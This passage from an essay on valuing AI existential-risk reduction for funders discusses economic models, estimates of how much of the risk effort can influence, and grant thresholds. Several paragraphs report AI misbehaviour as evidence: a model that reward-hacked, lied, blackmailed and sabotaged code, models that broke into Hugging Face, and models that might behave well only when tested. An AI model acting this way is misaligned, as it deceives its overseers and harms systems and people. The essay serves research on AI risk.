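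A donor can't use a society's standard, because the donor's money might otherwise save lives elsewhere. In Jones's model, the people who pay are the people whose lives are at stake, and they would otherwise spend the money on their own consumption. If a donor can save a life for $5,000, then removing a basis point of risk, which represents 800,000 of the world's eight billion people, is worthwhile only if it costs less than $4 billion. A project that costs $50 billion per basis point would be a poor choice for this donor, even though it would be a bargain for the American government. The donor's p_B is also smaller than Jones's, because Jones compares unlimited spending by everyone with no spending.

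### What societies pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but doubts that the usual value of a life shows what people will actually pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI with asteroids. The American government appears to spend far less on asteroid defense than Jones's method would justify.

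In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the large objects that pass near Earth, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA mission successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier generously puts the total American cost at $3 billion. Her rough guess is that the work halved the risk to the United States, which was about 2.4 in a million each year. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death by 12 in a million:

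$3 billion / (340 million people × 0.000012) ≈ $0.75 million per life

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use over the same ten years. A 2023 survey found that only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work, so lack of public support doesn't explain the difference.

Chevalier suggests two explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what they want. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether governments spend enough to guard against a very unlikely event. The second explanation seems more plausible, since few voters could say whether $300 million a year is a lot or a little for asteroid defense. It would also apply more strongly to AI, where even experts disagree about the probability.

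Countries also have a reason to let others pay. An American program that prevents extinction protects everyone, and Chevalier finds that countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defense. With AI, she worries that if the United States slowed its own development, other countries might speed theirs up to collect the economic benefits, which would be worse than free riding.

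A weakness of the asteroid comparison is that the implied value of life depends on her guess that the program halved the risk. If it cut the risk by only a twentieth, the same $3 billion would imply $7.5 million per life, exactly the benchmark. She acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if returns were less favorable than she assumed, though she thinks spending is probably low anyway.

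### Paying to remove the whole risk

Some economists arrive at even larger sums than Jones. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner choosing for humanity between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI that makes the economy grow much faster but may kill everyone. They ask how much risk the planner should accept and how much to pay to avoid it.

The results depend heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When θ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so enormous wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. With 30% growth under AI and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept these risks of immediate extinction:

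| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how people treat risks to their own income. They warn that nobody knows whether such estimates also describe how humanity should treat the risk of extinction.

For the second question, Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop AI and set θ at 1, to keep the answer low. The planner would then give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to remove even a risk of about 1%. They conclude that society underinvests in safety on a colossal scale.

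But their comparison is between risky AI and AI that is certain to go well, as if φ were 1 and the spending were guaranteed to succeed. Funders cannot buy that certainty. Someone might pay almost everything for a certain cure for a fatal disease and still sensibly refuse to spend $1,000 on a drug that has never worked.

Their formula also gives the value of a partial reduction. With the same inputs, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% is worth about 19% of consumption a year, and lowering it to 9.9% is worth about 2%. These are large sums, so the planner should welcome almost any program that reliably lowers the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the world is underinvesting depends on whether such programs exist, and Growiec and Prettner don't model what safety spending achieves.

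### Uncertain returns to safety research

Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focus on this gap. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. A regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive the safety research is.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who makes two promises. One is a ceiling on the monthly danger of permanently losing control of AI. The other is a deadline, under which no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. The danger at any moment is

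(danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. This is the same exponential shape as Jones's curve, but without a part that research can't remove. Given unlimited time, Gan's company could eliminate nearly all the danger. The deadline is what puts some futures out of reach.

Jones's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months, compared with a deadline of 30 months.

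The 2.9-month figure is a guess, however, because it depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan points out nobody has measured. He chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity is less than 57% of that value, even 30 months are too few, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

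He also finds a plan that works as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The company stops advancing for a year and does only safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

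Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce customers' losses from a pause in this scenario. A regulator who can rule out only values below 0.69 has to impose the full year's pause, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, a pause of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%. Research on the productivity of safety work could therefore be valuable even if it made no AI system safer.

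The other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, but delays the better services that a finished AI would provide. Taking it from customers involves a smaller loss if they can use most of the computing power that becomes free once development ends. A moderate sacrifice by customers, concentrated early in the period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

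Gan then tests what happens when the regulator has to fix the shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works. With the simple rules and kinds of technology he tried, committing early works almost as well as waiting to find out. In Jones's model, by contrast, the best budget can jump from nothing to several percent of GDP when φ changes slightly. The difference arises partly because Gan's scenario begins with a very high risk and fairly productive research, so some extra safety work is nearly always worthwhile.

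Committing early has greater drawbacks if safety research also makes AI more capable. A rule that sets aside a fixed share for safety then also speeds up development, and the regulator can't tell in advance how much delay or lost service the rule will involve.

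## How the influenceable share is estimated

In Jones's model, increasing p_B from 0.12% to 0.20% raises the best budget from zero to 5.9% of GDP. But nobody can measure p_B, because AGI will arrive only once. Every estimate is therefore a judgment, and the methods differ mainly in the question the estimator answers.

### Direct guesses

The simplest method is to estimate the share by judgment. Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each of the 40 or so inputs to his and Corlouer's model. Jones didn't try to narrow φ down and let it range from 0 to 1. Both choices are understandable when there are hardly any data.

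A direct guess at p_B means little unless the actor, baseline and ceiling are specified. It is easier to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the actor adds nothing to the baseline, and how likely it is if the actor raises effort to the ceiling. Suppose these estimates are 40% and 25%. If effort never makes a future worse, World A has a probability of 60%, World C 25%, and World B the remaining 15%.

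The subtraction magnifies errors. If each answer could be off by five points, p_B could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Still, if a funder says 50% when asked for p_B directly but gets 15% by subtraction, the funder learns that at least one of those estimates is wrong.

### What surveys ask

Large surveys of AI experts collect estimates of how large the risk is, but none appears to cover how far effort could change it. For example, Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose medians, like any probability of catastrophe, are consistent with many different values of p_B.

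Smaller surveys come a bit closer to estimating the influenceable share. In one survey of people who work on existential risk, 43 of 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. This shows where they would put additional money, but not how much they expect it to achieve.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of a Forecasting Research Institute project, describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their disagreements. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, put it at 0.12%. If both groups thought safety work could remove half the risk, their values for p_B would be 10% and 0.06%, which differ by a factor of almost 170.

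The participants also looked for questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Funders could likewise look for near-term results that would change their view of what safety work achieves, such as evidence on whether a method that works on today's models still works on much larger ones.

### Halving or doubling the field

Another approach is to ask how changes in the size of the safety field would affect the outcome. One published spreadsheet for people considering a career in AI safety started with the average impact per researcher. Its author supposed that, if AI would be misaligned by default and safety work is plausibly important, the research community has a 10% chance of averting disaster. Divided among 1,000 researchers, that is one basis point (0.01 percentage points) per career.

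A commenter objected that the last person to join does less than the average person, since a field of 500 seems to have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The author then corrected for this with an exponential curve whose steepness depends on what would happen if the field were half its size.

On such a curve, if half the field would do a fraction f of the good, the marginal researcher's impact as a share of the average is

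−2·ln(u) × u² / (1 − u²), where u = (1 − f)/f

If half the field would do 75% of the good, the share is 27%, which reduces the one basis point to about a quarter of a basis point. If half the field would do 90% of the good, the share is 5%. Raising the estimate from 75% to 90% therefore cuts the value of a career by a factor of about five.

The commenter preferred to think in doublings, and considered a 5 to 10% relative cut in risk for each doubling of cumulative effort. A funder might hope to get p_B by continuing the pattern. Suppose the risk is now 30%, would fall to 27% with twice the effort, and would have been 33.3% with half. At least two curves fit all three numbers:

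| Curve | Half the effort | Now | Twice the effort | Much more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling cuts risk by 10% | 33.3% | 30% | 27% | 10.5% at about 1,000 times |
| Exponential with a floor | 33.3% | 30% | 27% | 25.5%, however much more |

Measured from today's effort, p_B is 19.5% on the first curve, with a ceiling of about 1,000 times that effort, and 4.5% on the second, with no ceiling. Questions about halving and doubling effort work well for valuing the next grant, because both curves give nearly the same answer there, but poorly for estimating how much a very large program could do.

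Another reader of the spreadsheet doubted that any such curve is right. An organization of the right people might have a good chance of solving the problem even if a brilliant researcher working alone would have none. In that case, returns rise before they fall. Someone who imagines halving the field could then have in mind either the loss of a few ordinary projects or the breakup of the one team that matters.

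### Risk under different policies

Some people estimate the risk separately for different policies. In August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox summarized an interview about "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which countries let one another inspect their AI projects and pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like this happens at 5 to 20%. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

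The scenario from the same group that Gan used has a 75% risk when development runs at full speed. The difference between that and the 15% risk under Plan A probably overstates the policy's effect when read as the 60% of all futures it could save, because the countries that would adopt Plan A are probably safer than others to begin with.

Suppose a fifth of futures have cautious governments, and half of those adopt the plan. In cautious futures, the risk is 30% without the plan and 15% with it. In the other four fifths, governments are reckless, nobody adopts the plan, and the risk is 80%. Across all futures, the average risk is 15% where the plan is adopted and 74% where it isn't, a gap of 59 percentage points. But adopting the plan lowers the risk by only 15 points in cautious futures, the only ones where it might be adopted. A campaign that gets the plan adopted in another 1% of all futures,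 all of them cautious, therefore reduces the overall risk by 0.15 points, rather than the 0.59 points implied by the gap.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by imagining a future in which the plan narrowly passes, then asking what the risk would have been if it had narrowly failed. Funders need this comparison, though it is harder to make than giving a risk for each plan.

The no-effort baseline is also hard to define. In one online discussion, a participant put the chance of eventual AI takeover at 80 to 90% if people made no effort to avoid it, but warned that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent scenario because so much depends on what counts as effort. A company that trains its product to follow instructions is doing something about misalignment, whatever its motives. Forecasters can use a clearer baseline, such as the safety field staying at its present size.

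Estimates can also depend on when AI is assumed to arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* compares how much people could reduce the risk of AI takeover on shorter and longer timelines. It estimates that they could reduce the risk more on longer timelines, partly because there is more time to expand the resources available.

The post also finds that the future is worth about 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, where extreme concentration of power is more likely. On long timelines, authoritarian governments gain influence and the value drops again. So a funder who cares about more than survival should weight each date by the value of success as well as by p_B. The earlier funder's planning weights were one third on early AGI and two thirds on late AGI. If late success is worth 40% more, they become about 26% and 74%.

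### Breaking the risk into steps

Forecasters often divide a catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Bates does this in *Dissolving AI Risk*, using a range of values for each step. He finds that this method skews the result toward low risk, because one low value makes the whole product low.

If a catastrophe requires three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the average risk is 12.5%. In half the cases, at least two steps are at 10% and the risk is below 1%. In one case out of eight, all three are at 90% and the risk is 73%. Although the risk is low in most cases, this one accounts for nearly three quarters of the average risk.

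This depends on the steps being independent. If a common cause, such as how fast AI improves, is equally likely to put all three at 10% or all three at 90%, the average risk is 36.5%, and half of the possible worlds are extremely dangerous. Bates is confident about the pull toward low risk but says it holds only under certain assumptions about how the risk is structured. To estimate p_B, a funder also has to know which steps safety work can affect. If two of the three depend on facts of computer science, all the value of safety work must come from the third.

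The wording of a step can also hide the distinction that funders need. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports on discussions of an argument that includes the step that alignment is hard. Participants took this to mean that at least one advanced AI system somewhere is misaligned and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. This reading doesn't rule out careful developers with safe systems working alongside reckless ones.

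"Alignment is hard" covers both a future where the only problem is one careless company and one where nobody can make AI safe. Regulation might prevent disaster in the first, but only stopping AI development would prevent it in the second. We therefore learn almost nothing about p_B from a forecaster who is 80% sure that alignment is hard.

### Steam engines and Moon landings

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of how hard people think AI safety might be. Its labels run from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

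The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on the diagram by counting person-years of work:

| Project | Work counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Safety work only, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | All the rocketry leading up to it, over 69 years | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | Work so far, without a solution | 3,000–6,000 |
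| AI safety | Work so far, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The diagram ranks P versus NP as harder than the steam engine, even though people have put less work into it, so its scale measures more than effort. For problems ranked harder than Apollo, it measures how much they depend on new ideas that money can't easily buy.

The author compares AI safety today with each earlier project at the point when it had received the same amount of work. At 10,000 person-years, a middling figure, steam safety was in the 1880s and nearly done. Rocketry was around 1950, when few people expected a Moon landing within decades. The author thinks AI safety is further from the end than steam safety was but further along than rocketry, so its difficulty is probably between theirs. The author's gut feeling is that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the routine parts are excluded.

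If 10,000 person-years are 10% of the job, the whole job takes 100,000. The field grows by about 20% a year, so in five years its cumulative work will be about 2.5 times today's, and the job will be about 25% done. If growth rose to 50% a year, cumulative work would be four times today's, and the job would be 40% done. By this estimate, the job would be unfinished at either growth rate if AGI arrives in five years.

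A funder can use the comparison to estimate a rough p_B by allowing for more uncertainty about how much work the job needs. For example, the job might need between 15,000 and 3.5 million person-years, with an equal chance for each doubling in that range. If the baseline is five years of 20% growth, which brings total work to 25,000 person-years, and the ceiling is five years of 50% growth, which brings it to 40,000, then Worlds A and B each have a probability of about 9%, and World C has 82%. If people have done only 3,600 person-years so far, total work doesn't reach 15,000 even with the faster growth, so World B has a probability of zero.

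The reliability of these figures depends on the counts behind them, most of which came from AI chatbots. Two chatbots' counts for AI safety differed by a factor of two or more, and the author couldn't find a clear reason. The table also counts only safety work for steam engines but all work for rockets, because safety work is hard to separate from other work in rocketry. This makes Apollo look larger by comparison.

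A worse problem is that steam engines and Apollo both succeeded. A list of successes can't show how often projects of that size fail, or how many problems have no solution. Steam engineers also learned from boiler explosions, which were deadly but small enough that plenty of engineers survived to build the next boiler.

The difficulty of the technical problem isn't enough to sort futures into worlds. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doesn't expect people to fail if they only have to train away bad behavior that is easy to detect. A critic replied that governments and developers would fail even at that unless they took extinction more seriously. If the critic is right, some futures with an easy technical problem belong to World B, because somebody still has to make companies do the work.

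### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also divides possible futures by how hard it is to make AI safe. It describes what the company would do in each of three scenarios, but gives no probabilities for them.

In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely enough to align advanced AI, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These techniques include training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. Misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries would still be serious, and Anthropic might focus more on them.

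In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic expects its main contribution here to be finding the dangers and spreading safer ways to train AI. In the easier of these scenarios, researchers can make progress by improving current methods. In harder ones, the best hope may be interpretability, working out what a model is doing from its internal computations.

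In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control AI that is broadly smarter than people. Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn governments and others, so that they could prevent anyone from building it. If control is very hard but not quite hopeless, the world could halt AI progress and put its effort into safety research.

The three scenarios are nearly the same as Worlds A, B and C for a donor who funds only technical research, but they differ for other funders. A pessimistic scenario belongs to World C only if no available effort, such as a campaign, could stop people from building the technology. Otherwise it belongs to World B. An optimistic scenario might still end in catastrophe through misuse, so some of those futures may also be in World B or C. A funder who used the probabilities of the three scenarios as p_A, p_B and p_C would undervalue policy work in particular.

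Evidence about the scenario is also hard to interpret. Anthropic expects that, if its research goes well, it will produce models that behave well even on very hard tests. Such a model may be safe, or it may be clever enough to recognize a test and behave well only because of it. Anthropic thinks telling these apart is very difficult with interpretability and almost impossible with most other methods. The most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, so the company says it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has good evidence otherwise.

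Failed attempts to fix misalignment are easier to interpret than successful ones. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a procedure in which researchers audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment they find, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they should change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This reasoning suggests an intermediate scenario if researchers can fix faults one after another, and a pessimistic one if the same fault returns after every fix.

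A single result may still support more than one interpretation. In November 2025, Anthropic deliberately misused its own training environments and produced a model that mostly behaved well but persistently pursued high scores by cheating. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the model would lie, blackmail and sabotage code to keep cheating.

A careless company could have made such a model by accident, which is alarming. But the model failed Anthropic's usual alignment tests, and researchers could use it to practice catching a realistic misaligned model before a mistake is fatal. Both points raise the likelihood of a scenario that needs real effort, relative to one where everything is already fine or one where nothing works.

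### Updating the three probabilities

Funders can use Bayes' rule to update on such evidence. They multiply each world's probability by the likelihood of the evidence, meaning how probable it would be in that world, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the funder with shares of 20%, 50% and 30% sees some encouraging research:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
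| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the evidence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Probability after (product ÷ 0.65) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

World C loses over a third of its weight, but p_B rises only from 50% to 54%. If Q stays at 16%, the overall probability of success rises from 28% to 36%. The funder is now much more optimistic, but a given increase in Q is worth only 8% more.

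Updating on the evidence multiplies p_B by the evidence's likelihood in World B divided by its average likelihood across the three worlds, which here is 0.7/0.65. Good news is usually most likely in World A and least likely in World C, so its likelihood in World B tends to be near the average. As a result, most news shifts probability between World A and World C and changes p_B little.

A long run of good news, however, makes the influenceable share rise slightly and then fall, even though each piece of news is equally good. If the funder sees five independent pieces of evidence with these likelihoods, the probabilities become 58%, 41% and 1%. World C's probability is then close to zero, so further good news lowers World B's.

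Some evidence lowers p_B straight away. Suppose a powerful model passes very hard tests, a result Anthropic says would fit both the best and the worst scenarios. If the likelihoods of that result in worlds A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the same funder's probabilities move to 27%, 37% and 36%. Worlds A and C both become more likely, and p_B falls by a quarter. The probability of success still rises from 28% to 33%, so a funder who watched only that number would miss the fall in p_B, which is the change that matters for grants.

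These examples hold Q fixed, but evidence can also change Q. World B contains easy and hard futures, and good news is usually more likely in the easy ones. After good news, a funder should therefore raise the expected Q within World B as well, then calculate the marginal effect at the new point on the success curve.

### Two findings from 2026

Two events already described are conflicting evidence. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers succeeded at fixing small models in August 2026, but a month earlier OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

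The August result is good news but not decisive, because researchers could probably fix measurable faults in small models even if alignment is hopeless for AI smarter than people. Likelihoods for this result of 0.8 in World A, 0.7 in World B and 0.5 in World C seem reasonable. With these likelihoods, the funder's probabilities for the three worlds change from 20%, 50% and 30% to about 24%, 53% and 23%.

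The break-in is evidence against World A, because a future in which companies manage on their own should contain fewer such failures. It is much weaker evidence for World C over World B, since better security and supervision might have prevented it. If the break-in has likelihoods of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in Worlds A, B and C, and the two events are independent within each world, the funder's probabilities become 15%, 56% and 29%. Together, the two findings reduce World A's probability by a quarter, while their effects on World C nearly cancel out.

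All six likelihoods are guesses, and other people would choose differently. Someone who thinks the break-in reflects a deeper problem might use 0.4 for World B and 0.7 for World C, which gives a p_B of 48%. Someone who blames it on careless engineering might use 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 63%. This 15-point gap is large for two people who started from the same probabilities and saw the same two events. But it changes the value of a grant by less than a third, which is small compared with the disagreements about the starting probabilities.

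The break-in may also have changed the baseline, if it made companies and governments invest more in safety. That effect needs a separate adjustment, because it changes what others will do and isn't evidence about how hard the problem is. Suppose others' new effort would now save some futures that previously depended on the funder, equal to 5% of all futures. World A then rises from 15% to 20%, and World B falls from 56% to 51%. The world is safer, and the funder can change a smaller share of outcomes.

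## How funders use such estimates in deciding on grants

A funder who has settled on a value for p_B can turn a forecast about a grant into a price. If $1 billion of grants would raise Q by two percentage points, or 200 basis points, each basis point of overall risk costs $10 million when p_B is 0.5 and $50 million when it is 0.1. In general,

cost per basis point = money spent / (p_B × rise in Q, in basis points)

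The funder then needs a standard to compare the price with. For a foundation that plans to give away a fixed fortune, the natural standard is its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expects to make. If a grant available today costs more per basis point than that one, the foundation should turn it down and keep the money.

### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra gave the best-known public figure in 2021, when she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, starts with how the foundation split its money among three "worldviews": one aims to protect the long-term future, one to help the poorest people alive today, and one to help animals.

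Cotra describes two ways to divide money between worldviews. A funder can give each worldview a share that matches how plausible it seems, or can estimate how much is at stake under each and give everything to the one with the most at stake. With the first method, p_B matters only if it changes how plausible the funder finds the worldview. With the second, halving p_B halves the estimated value of AI grants. Cotra says one reason people hold back from the long-term worldview is doubt about whether anyone can do much to reduce existential risk. This is partly doubt about p_B, but she doesn't put a number on it.

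Open Philanthropy studied AI timelines much more thoroughly than p_B. While planning how to expand its giving in 2018 and 2019, it needed to know when AI might transform society. 80,000 Hours quotes Cotra as saying this felt like the most urgent empirical question for the budget. She wrote a long report on it, but the foundation published no comparable estimate of p_B.

The last-dollar estimate addressed a different worry, which was whether the long-term side could spend the whole fortune reasonably well. Staff were confident that the people working on present-day problems could. Cotra estimated that the long-term side's last grants would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of saving the world).

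The $20 billion was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, not for AI. That work seemed robust and could absorb a great deal of money. Cotra considered the figure conservative and thought AI safety was more cost-effective at the time. The figure was therefore a lower bound on what the foundation's last grant would achieve, and the actual last grant might achieve far more.

Even as a floor, $20 billion per basis point gives funders little guidance. At that price, saving one of the eight billion people alive today costs $25,000, about five times as much as saving a life through malaria charities. That is too much for a donor who cares only about people now living, but well worth paying for one who gives great weight to future generations. The floor is also too low to help funders choose AI grants. If the last dollars spent actually buy basis points at $1 billion each, a foundation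 that knows only the floor will wrongly accept grants that cost $5 billion or $10 billion per basis point.

### What donors would pay for a basis point

Later in 2021, donors and researchers debated online how much they should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. The person who started the discussion was comfortable with $100 million, if the estimate of the effect was solid, and leaned toward paying $300 million for work that couldn't wait. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the work itself but would pay for research and first steps, and he would refuse at prices far above $10 billion.

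He said he had worked backward from a single project, which he wouldn't name, that people had recently come to think was worth funding. A friend of his had divided the money available by the remaining risk, then adjusted for the difference between average and marginal grants. Participants thought the effective altruism movement had about $50 billion, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, or 1,667 basis points. That gives an average of $30 million per basis point.

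The friend's method assumes that the money would remove the entire risk, so that World C is empty. If the money could remove only a tenth of the risk, the average would be $300 million.

Another participant started from the belief that grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for reducing existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. If saving a life costs $4,250 and a basis point of existential risk represents 800,000 lives, global health charities would need $3.4 billion to do as much good as reducing the risk by one basis point. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million. The participant called this the wrong method because the answer follows from the starting belief.

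The $1 billion program above costs $5 million per basis point within World B. The table shows how hard it would be for the program to meet each price.

| Where the price comes from | Price per basis point | Lowest p_B at which the program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term grants do 100 times as much good as global health | $34 million | 15% |
| Comfortable price in the 2021 discussion | $100 million | 5% |
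| Long-term grants do 10 times as much good as global health | $340 million | 1.5% |
| Oliver Habryka's "very rough gut estimate" | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Saving present lives at $4,250 each | $3.4 billion | 0.15% |
| Cotra's last dollar | $20 billion | 0.025% |
| All future years, with ten billion people valued at $10,000 each per year and a 3% discount rate | $333 billion | 0.0015% |

The table mixes two kinds of price. The $333 billion is what a basis point might be worth to someone with unlimited money. A funder with a limited budget should consider what else the money could buy. At $3.4 billion per basis point, $50 billion would buy only about 15, so funders who think better grants exist should save their money for them.

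SoGive, a British charity evaluator, tried to derive a usable threshold from this debate. It normally rates charities that save a life for £5,000 as excellent. By that standard, a basis point is worth £4 billion if only people alive today count, and up to £2.5 × 10^55, far more money than exists, if everyone who might ever live counts. SoGive then collected other people's estimates, mostly from the 2021 discussion, and tentatively adopted their median of $1 billion, or £750 million.

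This is weak support for a standard. The person who started the discussion had since warned that his numbers were fragile and that people who relied on them would end up copying one another. He also thought the true price was probably higher. SoGive agreed that the estimates weren't good enough for the most important decisions and recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts.

One reader asked why SoGive needed a threshold when a donor could fund the best project first and work down the list until the money ran out. SoGive answered that with a threshold, a donor knows when to stop and wait for something better. But it saw no clearly reliable way for an outside evaluator to estimate how much risk a single project had removed, so it suggested applying the threshold to whole categories of work, such as AI safety projects in Europe.

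### Projects that do nothing or do harm

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model uses simulations to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For a project meant to reduce existential risk, users can enter the chance that it has no effect, the chance that any effect is harmful, and how large the effect might be.

Suppose a $10 million project has a 95% chance of having no effect. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk by ten basis points and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. These numbers are invented. The expected reduction is

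0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 0.2 basis points

and each basis point costs $50 million. Someone who leaves out the possible harm gets 0.35 basis points, at $29 million each. If the chance that an effect is harmful rises from 30% to 45%, the price jumps to $200 million, and at 50% the project is worthless on average.

A project may have no effect for two reasons, which a funder should consider separately. The future may be in World A or World C, where the outcome is already settled, or the project may fail, perhaps because nobody reads the research. Hiring better people makes failure less likely but can't change a settled outcome.

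### Coefficient Giving's bar

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the idea of a last dollar but has no public figure for AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes its traditional approach as "marginalist". Under this approach, money should move between funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. Within a fund, any grant that clears the cost-effectiveness bar should get money, even if it doesn't fit the foundation's strategy.

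Coefficient needs at least an implicit p_B to apply this rule to AI and malaria together. It does not state p_B or the height of the bar for AI in these accounts of its methods.

It does describe changes in its beliefs about the size of the opportunity. The CEO, who spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, initially doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Years of rapid progress in AI have changed how fast he expects it to advance. In early 2025, the technical safety team concluded that more capable AI was making safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. In effect, the team judged that an extra dollar would raise Q by more than before, and it more than tripled its giving that year.

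According to the Coefficient Giving letter, though, many of the best grants came about only after staff had found a founder or built an organization, so there was no application to rank at the start. These grants ended up far above the funding bar. In 2019, the foundation gave $250,000 to a side project run by students at Stanford. The program's first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it takes around 100 people in each of several rounds a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An estimate of the grant's value in 2019 would have depended almost entirely on a guess about whether the project would grow.

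Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. According to its account of the expansion, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Coefficient says it wants to generously fund teams it believes in, but still expects to turn down many good proposals.

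Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and spreads its money over work that seems useful in many different futures. A separate team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. This is close to what the timing models imply a funder should do when unsure of the arrival date, but Coefficient hasn't said how much weight it gives each date.

### Stated values at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

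In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, evaluators called recommenders give numbers for how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns giving out money, each choosing the best remaining use by their own numbers (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder gives similar numbers for the value of deferring to each recommender.

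A simplified example with two recommenders, Ann and Ben, shows the effect. Each has two payments of $100,000 to give:

| | Laboratory, first payment | Laboratory, second | Think tank, first | Think tank, second | School, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben's value | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |

Ann gives both payments to the laboratory and Ben gives both to the think tank. The school gets nothing, although its average value of 5 is higher than that of either second payment. The process rewards applicants with one enthusiastic supporter, which suits a fund that wants to back unusual ideas.

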